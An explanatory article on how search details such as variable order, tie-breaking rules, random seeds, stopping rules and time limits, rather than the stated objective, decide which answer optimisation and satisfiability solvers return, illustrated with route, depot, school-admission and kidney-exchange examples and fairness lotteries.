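# When search heuristics rather than objectives decide what an AI system does

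## What does it mean for the search to decide instead of the objective?

Many computer programs choose by searching. A route planner goes through possible routes and a chess program through possible moves, and each compares what it finds by a score. That score is the program's objective, which may be a quantity to minimize or maximize, or a goal that an option either meets or misses. People usually describe such a system by its objective alone. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Designing Agents*, treats this as typical of the field, with the designer specifying what the machine should compute but not how.

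The search procedure is the method that generates candidate answers and compares them. It includes an order for examining candidates, a stopping rule and often some random choices. Behaviour is search-dependent if it changes when the search procedure changes and the objective stays the same. If much of a system's behaviour is search-dependent, knowing its objective helps less in predicting what it will do than the usual description suggests.

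One system can have several objectives. The stated objective is the one that a designer or user writes down. The trained objective is the score that developers used to adjust a learning system. The computed objective is the quantity that the running program evaluates when it compares two candidates. The stated and computed objectives are the same in a route planner that adds up minutes because its designer asked for the fastest route, so we can simply say "objective" there. In other systems, the two can differ.

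The idea that the objective settles behaviour has a long history in economics. Herbert Simon described it in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, while arguing that it was incomplete. He called behaviour substantively rational when it suits given goals within given limits. On that definition, the actor contributes only the goals, and the surroundings determine the rest. His example was the problem of finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements, which he thought had exactly one rational solution. Procedural rationality depends instead on the process of deliberation, so an account of it has to describe how the actor reached the choice.

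The diet example is slightly oversimplified. It is a linear program, a problem in which the cost and everything subject to a limit rise in proportion to the quantities. Gurobi, a company that makes solvers (programs that find the best answer to a mathematically stated problem), says in its manual page *Concurrent Optimizer* that such problems quite commonly have more than one optimal solution. Two diets can tie for the lowest cost, and then even a perfect optimiser needs something besides its objective to choose between them.

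### The parts of a search

Besides an objective, a search needs a candidate set, which is the set of options it can choose from. Somebody may supply these as a list, or the program may build them as it runs. Candidates that meet every hard requirement are feasible. The program examines candidates in some order and usually keeps the best feasible one so far, called the incumbent. Candidates with the same score form a tie, and a tie-breaking rule picks one. Programmers often set this rule without meaning to, for example by writing "less than" where "less than or equal to" would also have worked.

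The stopping rule ends the search. It may do so at the first feasible candidate, after a minute, or when no candidates remain. Many solvers stop when the optimality gap is small enough. This gap is the distance between the incumbent and the best possible answer or, since the best answer is usually unknown while the search is running, between the incumbent and a proven bound on it. Gurobi's help page *What is the MIPGap* gives the relative form:

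gap = |bound − incumbent| / |incumbent|

Gurobi's default tolerance is 0.0001, or 0.01 per cent, according to its reference page *MIPGap*. A search that stops within this tolerance guarantees that its answer is within 0.01 per cent of the optimum. The answer may still fall short of the optimum, or it may already be the optimum, since a solver can find the best answer early and spend the rest of its run proving that nothing beats it.

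Programs that make "random" choices mostly draw them from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from one starting number, called the seed. With the same seed and inputs, the program makes the same choices. This is how Gurobi's solver can use random numbers to break ties throughout its work and still give identical results on every run. A restart abandons a search and begins again, usually with different random choices.

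Put together, the answer is a function of six things:

output = search(objective, candidates, order, tie-breaking rule, stopping rule, seed)

The objective and the candidates describe the problem, and the other four inputs describe the search, as does the restart rule if a program has one.

Economists use a similar function. In *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) model a choice as depending on a set of alternatives and a "frame", which is information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but affects the choice anyway. Their frames include the order of a list, the number of alternatives a person can seriously consider, and a deadline. They also define the set of all alternatives that a person would choose under at least one frame. We can build the same set for a program by holding the objective and candidates fixed, running it with every possible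 order, tie-breaking rule, stopping rule and seed, and collecting the answers. If every run gives the same answer, the objective determines the answer.

### Four cases

The simplest case is a tie, where the program compares every candidate correctly, several come out equally best, and the search order determines which one it picks. In *A model of choice from lists*, Rubinstein and Salant (2006) consider choosers who get the same result whether they choose from a whole list or split it in two, choose from each part, and then choose between the two winners. They prove that these are exactly the choosers who maximise some ranking and, within any group of tied options, always take the first or always take the last, so the order of the list can affect their choice only when options tie for best.

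Search also decides the outcome when it stops at the first option that is "good enough". Simon set out this idea in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, and later called it satisficing. For example, a person selling a house who receives offers one after another might have a price in mind and accept the first offer that reaches it. Simon's 1978 Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, describes the general scheme, in which the chooser forms an aspiration about how good an alternative to expect and searches until finding one that meets it. Aspirations rise where good alternatives are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. The scheme is appealing because it needs neither a full list of alternatives nor an estimate of what further searching would be worth.

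The drawback of satisficing is that the choice depends on the order in which alternatives appear. Salant (2011), in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, cites an internal American Airlines study from 1981, which found that travel agents booked the first flight on their screen 53 percent of the time. Salant also proves that any rule simpler than full maximisation has some order effect, where simplicity is measured by the number of distinct states a chooser needs while going down a list. A maximiser must remember the best alternative so far, and so needs nearly as many states as there are alternatives, while a satisficer needs to remember only that nothing acceptable has turned up yet. Even so, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, conclude that satisficing typically does worse than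 optimisation where the risks are known and can be highly effective where they are uncertain.

In other searches nobody has set a threshold, and the program would accept a better answer if it found one, but it never reaches the best. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight a side, allow about 10^24 legal variations. He also estimated that a selective procedure could cut the lines to examine in two test positions to fewer than 100. The lines it doesn't examine have no influence on the move. A local search, which improves one candidate by small changes, can likewise end in a local minimum, a candidate at least as good as all its neighbours but worse than one further off. The textbook's section *Local Search* describes random restarts as one remedy, since each begins in a different part of the space. The starting point then determines which minimum the search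 finds, and unless the program checks the rest of the space systematically, it may be unable to establish that no better answer exists.

Finally, the system may not compute its stated objective at all. Simon saw a human example in Milwaukee in the 1930s. Two agencies ran the city's playgrounds together and appeared to agree on the programme's aims, yet they argued continually over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could calculate how much a dollar spent on either contributed to the shared aim, so each relied on a substitute that was easier to judge. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance. Simon stressed that the shared goal does not determine which substitute people will adopt. A language model agent may be a similar case, since its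 instructions state a goal while the underlying model computes probabilities for the next piece of text.

### Four routes across a region

Suppose a driver wants the cheapest of four routes across a region. Route A costs 14, B costs 11, and C and D cost 10 each. A program examines them in that order, and it has a proof that no route can cost less than 10.

A first-feasible search returns the first route it finds, which is A, the highest-cost of the four. A search with a 10% tolerance computes A's gap as 4/14, or 28.6%, and continues. B's gap is 1/11, or 9.1%, so the search returns B. (Dividing by the bound instead of the incumbent would make B's gap exactly 10%, and the result would depend on whether the tolerance includes its own limit.) An exact search examines all four routes. It makes C the incumbent, then finds that D has an equal cost. If only a strictly lower cost replaces the incumbent,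 the program returns C. If an equal cost is enough, it returns D. All four programs could be labeled "finds a cheap route", but each returns a different one.

Reversing the order to D, C, B, A changes all four outputs. The first-feasible search and the search with a tolerance both return D, the latter because D's gap is zero. The exact search that keeps its incumbent switches from C to D, and the one that replaces it switches from D to C. The driver's cost falls by 4 in the first-feasible search and by 1 in the tolerance search, and stays at 10 in both exact searches.

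If we restore the original order and cut D's cost to 9, the bound must also fall to 9, because 10 is no longer a true floor. The first-feasible search still returns A, and would do so even if D cost 0. Both exact searches return D, and the tie-breaking rule no longer matters because there is no tie. For the search with a tolerance, B's gap is now 2/11, or 18.2%, which is too large. C's gap is 1/10, exactly 10%. Gurobi's rule requires a gap smaller than the tolerance, so the search passes over C and returns D. A rule that accepted "at most 10%" would return C.

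| Search procedure | Order A, B, C, D | Order D, C, B, A | Order A, B, C, D, with D at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feasible | A (14) | D (10) | A (14) |
| Gap below 10% | B (11) | D (10) | D (9) |
| Exact, keeps incumbent on equal cost | C (10) | D (10) | D (9) |
| Exact, replaces incumbent on equal cost | D (10) | C (10) | D (9) |

The tolerance search responds to the cheaper D before evaluating it, and only through the updated bound. Without that update, the search would stop at B as before and report a gap of 9.1% when the true gap was 18.2%.

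### Changing one thing at a time

The test in this example works for any system whose parts an investigator can change separately. The investigator varies the search while holding the objective fixed, then varies the objective while holding the search fixed. An answer depends on the search if it changes in the first step, and on the objective if it changes in the second. Many answers will depend on both, as those of the tolerance search above do.

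Rubinstein and Salant formalize the first half as order invariance, which a chooser has if every reordering of a list leads to the same choice. Software companies have a practical version. IBM's *Evaluating variability* documents a tool in the company's CPLEX solver that solves the same problem several times, with a different random seed each time. Gurobi warns that merely reordering a problem's variables or constraints may change the result.

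Either half alone can mislead. In the reversed order, the first-feasible search returns D, one of the two best routes, and an observer who saw only that run might credit the objective. But the search still returns D if D's cost rises to 20. The last row of the table could mislead in the opposite direction. The program returns D both before and after the cut in D's cost, so it seems to ignore cost, but the cut only strengthened a choice it had already made. If D's cost rises to 11, that search switches to C. The change in the objective therefore has to be one that should change the answer.

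A system that never responds to the stated objective may be responding to a different one. First-feasible search ignores cost, but it does check whether a route reaches the destination, and all four routes tie on that measure. Rubinstein and Salant likewise note that satisficing in general can be described as maximising a ranking with only two levels, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. Whether a choice counts as stopping early or as breaking a tie therefore depends on which objective one has in mind.

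Search-dependence also comes in degrees. If the original four routes are shuffled at random, first-feasible search returns each of them a quarter of the time, at an average cost of 11.25. Search with the 10% tolerance returns B, C or D with equal probability, at an average cost of about 10.33. Exact search returns C or D with equal probability, always at a cost of 10. The objective still doesn't predict which of the two it will return, but the choice no longer affects the cost.

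Letting the search decide can be harmless. Simon's example was a chess player who finds a forced mate and plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate. Simon thought it would be very hard to predict which mating move the player would choose, because no theory predicts the order in which people examine alternatives. The player wins either way. Ties matter more when the candidates differ in something the objective leaves out. In kidney exchange, for example, the choice among optimal plans affects which patients receive a transplant, so *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) proposes choosing by lottery.

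## How does a solver choose among answers its objective ranks as equal?

Timetables, delivery plans and factory schedules often need whole numbers, such as the number of depots to open. People usually write such a problem as a mixed-integer program, which has a linear objective to minimise, linear constraints, and some variables that must be whole numbers. Several solvers, including IBM's CPLEX, Gurobi's solver and the non-commercial SCIP, can find the lowest possible objective value and prove that no plan has a lower one. The proof concerns only that value, so it holds equally for every plan that achieves it.

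### Branch and bound, step by step

These solvers use versions of branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into smaller ones and discards those that cannot improve on the incumbent, the best solution found so far. Suppose a firm can open depots in three towns, A, B and C, at a cost of 1 each. A road joins each pair of towns, and every road needs a depot at one or both ends. One depot leaves a road uncovered, while any two cover all three. So there are three optimal plans: A and B, A and C, or B and C.

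The solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program that remains, called the relaxation. *Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming* (Lodi and Tramontani, 2013) explains that general-purpose methods do this efficiently even when the original problem is very hard. Here the cheapest fractional plan puts half a depot in each town and costs 1.5. Every whole-number plan also satisfies the relaxation, so none can cost less than 1.5. Whole depots cost whole amounts, so a whole-number plan must cost at least 2.

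Next the solver may try heuristics, quick methods for turning the fractional plan into a usable one. Rounding every half up gives three depots at a cost of 3. This plan becomes the incumbent, with a gap of 1/3. Another heuristic might then remove depots the plan doesn't need. Here it can remove any one of the three, but no more. It removes A if it checks the towns in alphabetical order and C if it checks them in reverse. Either way, the remaining two depots cost 2, which equals the bound, so the gap is zero and the solver stops. A solver stores its variables as the columns of a table and its constraints as the rows, and in this case the order of the columns determines which plan it returns.

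If the heuristics fail, the solver branches. It picks a variable with a fractional value and creates two subproblems, called nodes, one with the variable rounded down and the other with it rounded up. All three variables equal one half, so they may tie for selection. Suppose the solver picks A. If A has no depot, B and C both need one. If A has a depot, only the road between B and C is still uncovered, and the relaxation's optimal value is 2 however the solver divides one depot between those towns. The simplex method, a standard procedure for linear programs, ends at a corner of the set of feasible plans. The subproblem with a depot at A has two equally good corners, one with the second depot at B and one with it at C.

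The order in which the solver visits the nodes now matters too. If it begins with the node that has no depot at A, it returns B and C. If it begins with the other node, it returns A and B or A and C, depending on the corner. The first plan it finds matches the bound, so it discards the remaining nodes. The search can therefore return any of the three plans with a complete proof of optimality.

Large problems have many more ties of this kind. The simplex method describes a corner by a basis, the list of variables it solves for while the others are fixed at their limits, and many bases can be optimal at once. Fischetti, Lodi and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Improving branch-and-cut performance by random sampling* that, to their knowledge, all implementations at the time returned an arbitrary one. These bases are equally good for the linear program, but they lead to different heuristic solutions,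 branching and cutting planes. Cutting planes are extra constraints that remove fractional plans without removing any whole-number ones.

Most of a solver's other decisions also involve scoring candidates and taking the best. In *MIPLIB 2010*, the paper accompanying a standard collection of test problems, Koch, Achterberg and colleagues identify imperfect tie-breaking as one cause of unstable behaviour. When scores tie and no secondary criterion separates them, the order of the candidates or a rounding error in the last digit may determine the choice. Branching on a different variable changes the linear programs further down the search tree, which changes the cuts and the heuristics' starting points, then the incumbents, and then which nodes the solver can discard. Better scores would only partly solve the problem. Lodi and Tramontani point out that nobody knows how to define the best basis,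 and that a perfect score for branching might require the full enumeration that the solver is trying to avoid.

### Deterministic but arbitrary

A solver that breaks ties by taking the first candidate in the list follows a deterministic rule, but the rule gives no reason to prefer that candidate. Because the solver repeats its choice every time, the choice can look more meaningful than it is. A fixed random seed also makes arbitrary choices repeatable. In an example from Gurobi, a small model called misc07 takes 1.322 units of work with seed 0 and 1.410 with seed 1. Seed 0 is the default, so a user who never changes it gets the same arbitrary tie-breaks every run. CPLEX's default seed changes with each release, according to the blog post *CPLEX Performance Variability* (2015), so a software update can change the tie-breaks even if none of its improvements affects the model.

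Fixing the seed is not enough to repeat a run exactly. Gurobi warns that rounding a coefficient or supplying a different starting solution can change the result. It also warns about Python sets, which do not guarantee an order. A script that keeps its variables in a set may build the model in a different order each time, giving a deterministic solver different input even though the program and data look the same.

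Hardware can affect which solution a solver returns because processors and compilers can round differently. IBM says that these differences can lead CPLEX to another optimal solution with the same objective value. It adds that neither solution is better, which is true of the objective value, but the people a plan affects might prefer one of them. In reply to Zambara's forum post, *Deterministic behaviour in different machines*, a Gurobi staff member similarly said that when a linear program has several optimal solutions, the solver may return a different one on different hardware.

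Modern solvers also divide their work among parallel threads. If a solver used each thread's results as soon as they arrived, small differences in timing would break ties. CPLEX's default parallel mode prevents this, while its optional "opportunistic" mode allows it. Gurobi can run independent searches side by side, and if two finish at nearly the same moment, the answer can vary between runs. The number of threads also has an erratic effect on running time. When Koch and colleagues solved one model on a 32-core machine with different numbers of threads, adding one more thread shortened the run in 14 cases and lengthened it in 17.

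### How much do arbitrary choices change a run?

Performance variability is a change in a solver's performance caused by a seemingly neutral change to its input or surroundings. Emilie Danna drew attention to it in a 2008 talk, which Lodi and Tramontani recount. She ran the same version of CPLEX on a sports-scheduling model called 10teams. It needed 2,731 simplex iterations and no branching on a Linux machine, but 122,948 iterations and 1,426 nodes on a machine running AIX, IBM's version of Unix. *When Solvers Get Moody* (Adegbindin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that the runs took 0.41 and 41.39 seconds, respectively.

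To find out how common this was, Koch and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of 67 models, making 100 versions of each, and solved them all with SCIP. Depending on the model, the slowest version took between 1.29 and 915 times as long as the fastest. For the model enlight13, the ten fastest orders took under three minutes each, while nearly a fifth of the orders reached the ten-hour limit. Solving all 67 models in their original order took 45.1 hours. Choosing the best order for each would have cut this to 25.5 hours, and choosing the worst would have taken 3.82 times as long as the original order.

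Variation on this scale can mislead people who compare solvers. Lodi and Tramontani describe a demonstration by Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci, who selected 38 models that had been difficult for CPLEX and added to each a constraint that excluded no solutions. They made nine copies of each model, listing the constraint's variables in a different random order each time. CPLEX became faster on eight of the nine resulting sets, by as much as 25 per cent. The constraint had only changed the order in which CPLEX loaded the variables. Because Fischetti and Monaci had picked models on which the original order did badly, almost any other order was likely to do better.

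Several companies' solvers have this problem. Fischetti, Lodi and colleagues made ten shuffled versions of each model in two standard test sets and ran them on the commercial solvers CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress. The three had similar overall variability, but many models were steady on one solver and unsteady on another.

A much larger experiment suggests that solve time is fairly steady for most models but varies enormously for a minority. In *When Solvers Get Moody*, Adegbindin and colleagues ran SCIP 100 times on each of 1,009 models, changing the seed and shuffling the rows and columns, with a four-hour limit. One model usually finished in well under a minute but hit the limit in 11 runs. Another was on the official list of unsolved problems, and two of its 100 runs proved an optimal answer, one after about two minutes and the other after nearly three hours. Variability tended to be higher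 in models with more opportunities for ties, as indicated by a large share of variables that could enter the basis without changing the objective value and by repeated objective coefficients.

That is a correlation, but a second experiment changed the basis directly. Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), in *Mitigating Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers via LP State Steering*, built a 13-variable problem whose first relaxation has many tied solutions. They replaced SCIP's solution with another that had the same objective value and left the branching rule unchanged. Over 1,000 seeds, the largest search fell from 20 nodes to 8. The replacement reduced the number of nodes in 739 runs and never increased it. They designed this problem to show the effect, and the gains on 130 benchmark models were more modest. Steering each run to the single most promising basis raised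 the number of runs solved from 3,792 to only 3,812, out of about 6,500. Running the five most promising at once raised it to 3,894, but used six processors instead of one. This suggests that good bases often exist but are hard to recognise in advance.

Fischetti, Lodi and colleagues developed a method that does not need to recognise good bases. It processes the first node several times, using a different seed each time to vary the basis, then starts one final search with the cutting planes and feasible solutions from every pass. With ten passes, results at the first node became much more stable. CPLEX 12.5.1 included a version with fewer passes, tuned for speed.

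One could instead try to remove the arbitrary input by sorting every model into a standard order before solving it. In a master's thesis from Milan, *Automatic Matrix Decomposition for Reducing Performance Variability in Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers*, Pedranzini (2025) tested this with Gurobi. A model with only 63 variables took 102.94 seconds in its original order and 63.99 and 98.16 seconds in two shuffled ones. When Pedranzini shuffled models in ten large blocks, the best sorting method reduced the variation in solving effort by about 30 per cent. When he shuffled every row and column separately, the same method made almost no difference. Some of his rules made the shuffled versions more alike, but solving effort still varied because moving even a few columns can redirect a search.

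### Satisfiability solvers and default values

In a satisfiability problem, the solver looks for true or false values for a list of variables that together meet every condition in a given list. All assignments that meet the conditions rank equally. The solver picks a variable, gives it a trial value, works out what follows, and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Modern solvers also add a condition after each contradiction to prevent the same conflict.

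Two heuristics affect which answer the solver returns. The first picks the next variable to assign, usually favouring those involved in recent conflicts. Before any conflict has occurred, it may follow the variables' numbering. The second picks the value to try first. MiniSat, an influential solver, tries false by default, while the newer CaDiCaL tries true. When they assign a variable again, many solvers first try the value it last held.

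Suppose at least one of ten machines must be running and nothing else matters. Of the 1,024 possible settings, 1,023 are acceptable. A solver that tries "off" first turns off the first nine machines in its variable order, and the condition then forces the last one on. A solver that tries "on" first turns on all ten. Someone who saw only the first answer might think the solver was trying to minimise the number of machines running, though the problem has no such objective. These defaults have less influence in a tightly constrained problem, because the conditions determine more of the values.

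### Restarts and very long runs

The same early choices affect how long a solver runs, since a bad one can commit it to a huge region that contains no solution. Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues studied this in *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2000). A distribution of run times has a heavy tail if the chance of a run lasting longer than t shrinks only as a power of t:

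P(T > t) ≈ C · t^(−α), with α below 2

Under such a law, extremely long runs are far more common than under a bell curve. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. A real search over finitely many assignments must end, so the law can describe it only over a limited range of run lengths, but that range may include runs too long to wait for. The remedy is to add some randomness to the search and restart it after a short time, perhaps with a longer limit on each new attempt.

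Restarting a solver with a new random seed can greatly reduce its mean run time. Suppose half of all runs take 1 second and the other half take 10,000, so the mean is about 5,000 seconds. If the program stops each unfinished run after 1 second and tries again with a new seed, each attempt has an even chance of success. The program then needs two attempts on average, and the mean falls to 2 seconds. The chance of still having no answer after ten seconds is 1 in 1,024. This depends on the attempts being independent, as it would for any program that retries, including a language model agent.

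It also depends on the cutoff. If the program restarted after a quarter of a second, it would never finish. Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proposed a schedule in 1993 for cases where nobody knows the right cutoff. Its run lengths, in multiples of some unit, are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Most runs are short, but longer ones keep appearing. The expected time is provably within a logarithmic factor of the best schedule's. In the example above, a unit of one second gives a mean of about 2.2 seconds. A unit of a quarter of a second, which was hopeless as a fixed cutoff, gives a mean of about 5.6 seconds.

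Running several copies at once is another way to exploit luck. *Fast Matrix Multiplication Without Tears* (2023) recommends it for a search in which the best seed found a solution in 0.98 seconds and the worst took 245. For two independent copies, Adegbindin, Dietrich and Pender (2026), in *To Race or Not to Race?*, work out exactly when this saves processor time. If μ is the mean run time and X₁ and X₂ are the times of two runs, they define

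G = E|X₁ − X₂| / 2μ

The first of the two copies to finish takes μ(1 − G) on average. Both copies run until then, so together they use 2μ(1 − G) of processor time, which is less than μ only if G exceeds 1/2. In the example with runs of 1 and 10,000 seconds, G is just under 1/2, so two copies halve the average wait to about 2,500 seconds but save no processor time. Restarting does far better in this example because it abandons slow runs, whereas two copies that both start badly keep running.

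On real models, the benefit of running several seeds is uneven. *To Race or Not to Race?* grouped about 99,000 past SCIP runs into sets of four seeds. A single seed proved optimality within four hours 43.0 per cent of the time. At least one of four did so 45.7 per cent of the time, but the four together used nearly four times the processor time. On the 113 models that only some seeds solved, the figures were 47.5 and 70.7 per cent, though those models could be identified only after the runs. In a new test on 130 models with a two-hour limit, running four copies from the start solved 73, no more than a single copy did.

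### When a time limit turns speed into an answer

Nearly all of these experiments measure time or the size of the search, and few record which optimal solution the solver returned. Koch and colleagues say that a different path often leads to a different solution, because most models have several optimal ones, but they don't count how often this happens. A solver that runs until it proves optimality returns the same objective value, within its tolerances, whether it takes a second or a day. Danna's hundredfold difference in time is therefore not evidence that the two machines returned different schedules.

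A time limit can make the answers unequal, because a solver that runs out of time returns its incumbent, the best solution it has found so far. *CPLEX Performance Variability* reports 85 runs of CPLEX on one cost-minimisation model, each with a different seed and a 60-second limit. One run found a solution costing 11, which the author was fairly confident was optimal. Three found solutions costing 12, and the other 81 ended with a cost of 144. Only the seed differed between runs, yet the highest cost was about thirteen times the lowest. In this case, the gap would warn a user that an answer of 144 might be poor, since the lower bound of about 9.4 gives it a gap of more than 93 per cent.

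A solver sometimes has no incumbent to return. In a sample log from IBM, CPLEX tries one problem with 30 seeds and limits each run to 8 seconds. Eleven runs found an optimal solution, the fastest in 0.14 seconds, and the other 19 found no solution. At those rates, repeating 8-second runs with fresh seeds would take about 17.6 seconds on average to succeed. Cutting each run off at 1.6 seconds would reduce that to about 9 seconds, but this estimate is rough because only five of the 30 runs succeeded that quickly.

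Totals over many problems can hide this dependence. *Mixed-integer programming formulations for the quadratic bin packing problem* (2026) reports results for five Gurobi seeds. With one formulation, Gurobi solved between 385 and 390 problems on each seed, but only 376 were solved with every seed, while 400 were solved with at least one. For the other 24 problems, whether the user got a proof depended on the seed. The seed can also matter for small models. Gurobi lists five runs of a model called glass4 that differ only in their seed. They take between 8.79 and 47.46 seconds, and only one would have finished within a 15-second limit.

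Restarts can affect which answer a solver returns even without an overall deadline. If the 1-second runs in the earlier example always end at one solution and the 10,000-second runs at another, a program that restarts every second will never return the second solution, no matter how good it is in ways the objective doesn't measure.

How far a search gets in a given time also depends on what else the computer is doing, so two runs with the same seed and time limit can stop at different points and return different incumbents. Gurobi offers a work limit, which counts computational effort instead of seconds. With the same inputs on the same machine, the search then stops at the same point and returns the same answer every time, though a different seed might still change that answer.

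## Who gains or loses when the solver makes the choice?

A solver's choice among tied plans can matter a great deal to the people affected. *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* (Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school with three free places and five applicants, two of them twins who will only enrol together. The objective is to fill as many places as possible. The school can admit the twins and any one of the other three children, or it can admit the other three. With their default settings, Gurobi and CPLEX always returned the plan without the twins, although the other three plans also fill every place. Choosing that plan 40 per cent of the time, and each of the plans with the twins 20 per cent of the time, would give every child a 60 per cent chance of admission.

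Both solvers returned the same plan regardless of variable order. Someone who tested for search-dependence only by reordering the input would wrongly conclude that the objective had ruled out the twins.

### How a kidney exchange works

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to give one but medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange programme lets such patient-donor pairs swap donors. In a two-way cycle, each pair's donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. In a three-way cycle, each donor gives to the next patient around the circle. Hospitals perform all the operations in a cycle at the same time so no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Each extra pair needs another operating room and surgical team, so programmes usually limit cycles to two or three pairs.

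A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who offers a kidney without being paired with a patient. That donor gives to the patient in one pair, whose donor gives to the patient in the next, and so on. The last donor can give to someone on the ordinary waiting list or start another chain later.

Programmes collect pairs for a while and then compute a plan for the whole pool. European programmes typically do this every three months, according to *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2021). The main objective is usually to maximise the number of transplants. Since a donor can give only one kidney, the chosen cycles and chains cannot overlap. A computer can find the best plan quickly if the programme allows only two-way swaps, but nobody knows a method that is fast in every case with three-way cycles, so programmes use integer programming.

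### Three plans for five patients

Farnadi, St-Arnaud and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Fairness in Kidney Exchange Programs*, illustrate the problem with a pool of six vertices. Vertices 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 are patient-donor pairs, and vertex 5 is an altruistic donor. No cycle or chain may have more than three vertices. Every possible cycle includes pair 3, so a plan can use only one cycle. The chain from donor 5 to patient 3 and then patient 4 treats two people, but three different cycles each treat three:

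| Cycle | Patients treated | Patients left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 6 | 1, 2 |

The objective guarantees patient 3 a kidney, because all three plans include that patient. It also guarantees kidneys to two of the other four patients, but the solver decides which two. If the solver always returns the first plan, patients 4 and 6 have no chance of a transplant, though an equally good plan would treat both.

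A programme could draw one of the three plans at random, with equal probability. Patients 1 and 6 would then each have a one-in-three chance of a transplant, and patients 2 and 4 a two-in-three chance. Tossing a coin between the first and last plans would be fairer, since it gives each of these four patients a one-in-two chance. No lottery can give the worst-off patient a better chance, because no plan treats both patient 1 and patient 6. All of these methods produce three transplants.

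### How many optimal plans are there?

To see how often such ties occur, Farnadi and colleagues generated 600 pools from a Canadian and a US dataset, with 20 to 70 vertices each. They then tried to list every optimal plan for each pool. The averages for the smallest and largest pools were:

| Average number per pool | Canada, 20 vertices | Canada, 70 vertices | US, 20 vertices | US, 70 vertices |
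|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans with the most transplants | 35 | 616,120 | 256 | 788,673 |
| Different sets of patients in those plans | 12 | 2,750 | 31 | 10,953 |
| Plans left after secondary criteria | 8 | 9,318 | 76 | 42,478 |

Most of these ties make no difference to who gets a kidney, because many plans treat the same patients through different cycles. The Canadian pools with 70 vertices have an average of 616,120 tied plans but only 2,750 different sets of patients. Even so, the objective leaves far too many sets to determine who is treated. Some programmes add secondary criteria, such as the number of separate cycles, which remove most of the tied plans but leave thousands in the larger pools.

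The true averages for large pools may be higher, because the team's best method failed to list all the plans within 30 minutes for half of the larger pools, and pools with the most plans probably take longest to finish. In the US data, the average number of plans left after secondary criteria falls from 142,137 at 50 vertices to 42,478 at 70, possibly because the average leaves out the hardest large pools.

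The team compared several lotteries with the usual practice of carrying out the first optimal plan the solver returns. In larger pools, the worst-off patient's chance of a transplant was close to zero under the usual practice and much higher under the lotteries. A single fixed plan gives each patient a chance of either 0 or 1, so it cannot spread the risk of being left out across patients.

Changing the solver's random seed did not help, because the solver returned the same plan every time even though it was one of many. Farnadi and colleagues say that the plan depends heavily on the order in which the data enter the system and on how programmers implemented the optimisation. A more reliable way to check for ties is to add a constraint that forbids the first answer, then solve again. If the new answer has the same objective value, the two are tied. The team used this method to list plans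 one by one, but for large pools it was much slower than their best alternative.

### Drawing lots for a transplant

*Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, by Claire Chang, Arin Khare and David Shmoys, shows that a programme can compute a fair lottery without listing every plan. The fairest lottery here is the one that maximises the lowest chance that any pair has, then the next lowest, and so on. The method starts with a few plans and computes the fairest lottery over them. The solver then searches for another plan that would improve the lottery, which tends to be one that includes neglected pairs, and the process repeats until no such plan exists. For a pool of 200 pairs and 10 altruistic donors, this took about ten seconds on a laptop.

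Chang, Khare and Shmoys tested the method on 25 pools of that size, built from the records of a US exchange programme. Pairs that the ordinary solver almost never chose had about a one-in-five chance of being chosen under the lottery. The lottery did not reduce the number of transplants, since every plan in it had the maximum number.

Some pairs, however, do not appear in any maximum plan. Suppose pairs 2, 3 and 4 can form a three-way cycle, and pair 1 can only swap with pair 2. The maximum plan treats patients 2, 3 and 4, so the objective itself excludes patient 1. A coin toss between the two exchanges would give patient 1 an even chance but cut the expected number of transplants from 3 to 2.5. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2022), in *Adaptation, Comparison and Practical Implementation of Fairness Schemes in Kidney Exchange Programs*, argue for including smaller plans like this swap in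 a lottery, because otherwise these patients have no chance.

If a programme uses only two-way and three-way cycles, any pair that can be in a cycle can be in a plan that treats at most three fewer patients than the maximum. At worst, the pair needs two partners who are each already in a separate three-way cycle. Breaking both cycles removes six patients from the plan, and the new cycle adds three. In about half of the 25 pools, plans with at most one fewer patient than the maximum were enough to give every such pair some chance. The rules about which exchanges are possible affected the total much more than fairness did. Allowing three-way cycles as well as two-way swaps raised the average number of patients treated from 35 to 47.

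Chang, Khare and Shmoys found that shuffling the order of the variables and constraints before each run, then accepting whatever plan the solver returned, worked nearly as well as the computed lottery. The lottery did more for the pairs with the lowest chances, but shuffling needs no new optimisation method. Shuffling the labels of the pairs before building the model gave similar results.

Shuffling and the lottery reduced waiting times almost equally. The team simulated a programme in which one of the 25 pools arrived every 30 days and unmatched pairs stayed on. With two-way and three-way cycles allowed, all three methods matched about 1,531 of the 5,000 pairs. The average wait was 88 days with the ordinary solver and 84 with either alternative. The longest-waiting tenth of matched patients waited at least 241 days with the ordinary solver and about 224 with the others. These gains are modest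 and cover only patients who eventually found a match. They probably arise because a pair that the solver passes over one month gets a new place in the order the next.

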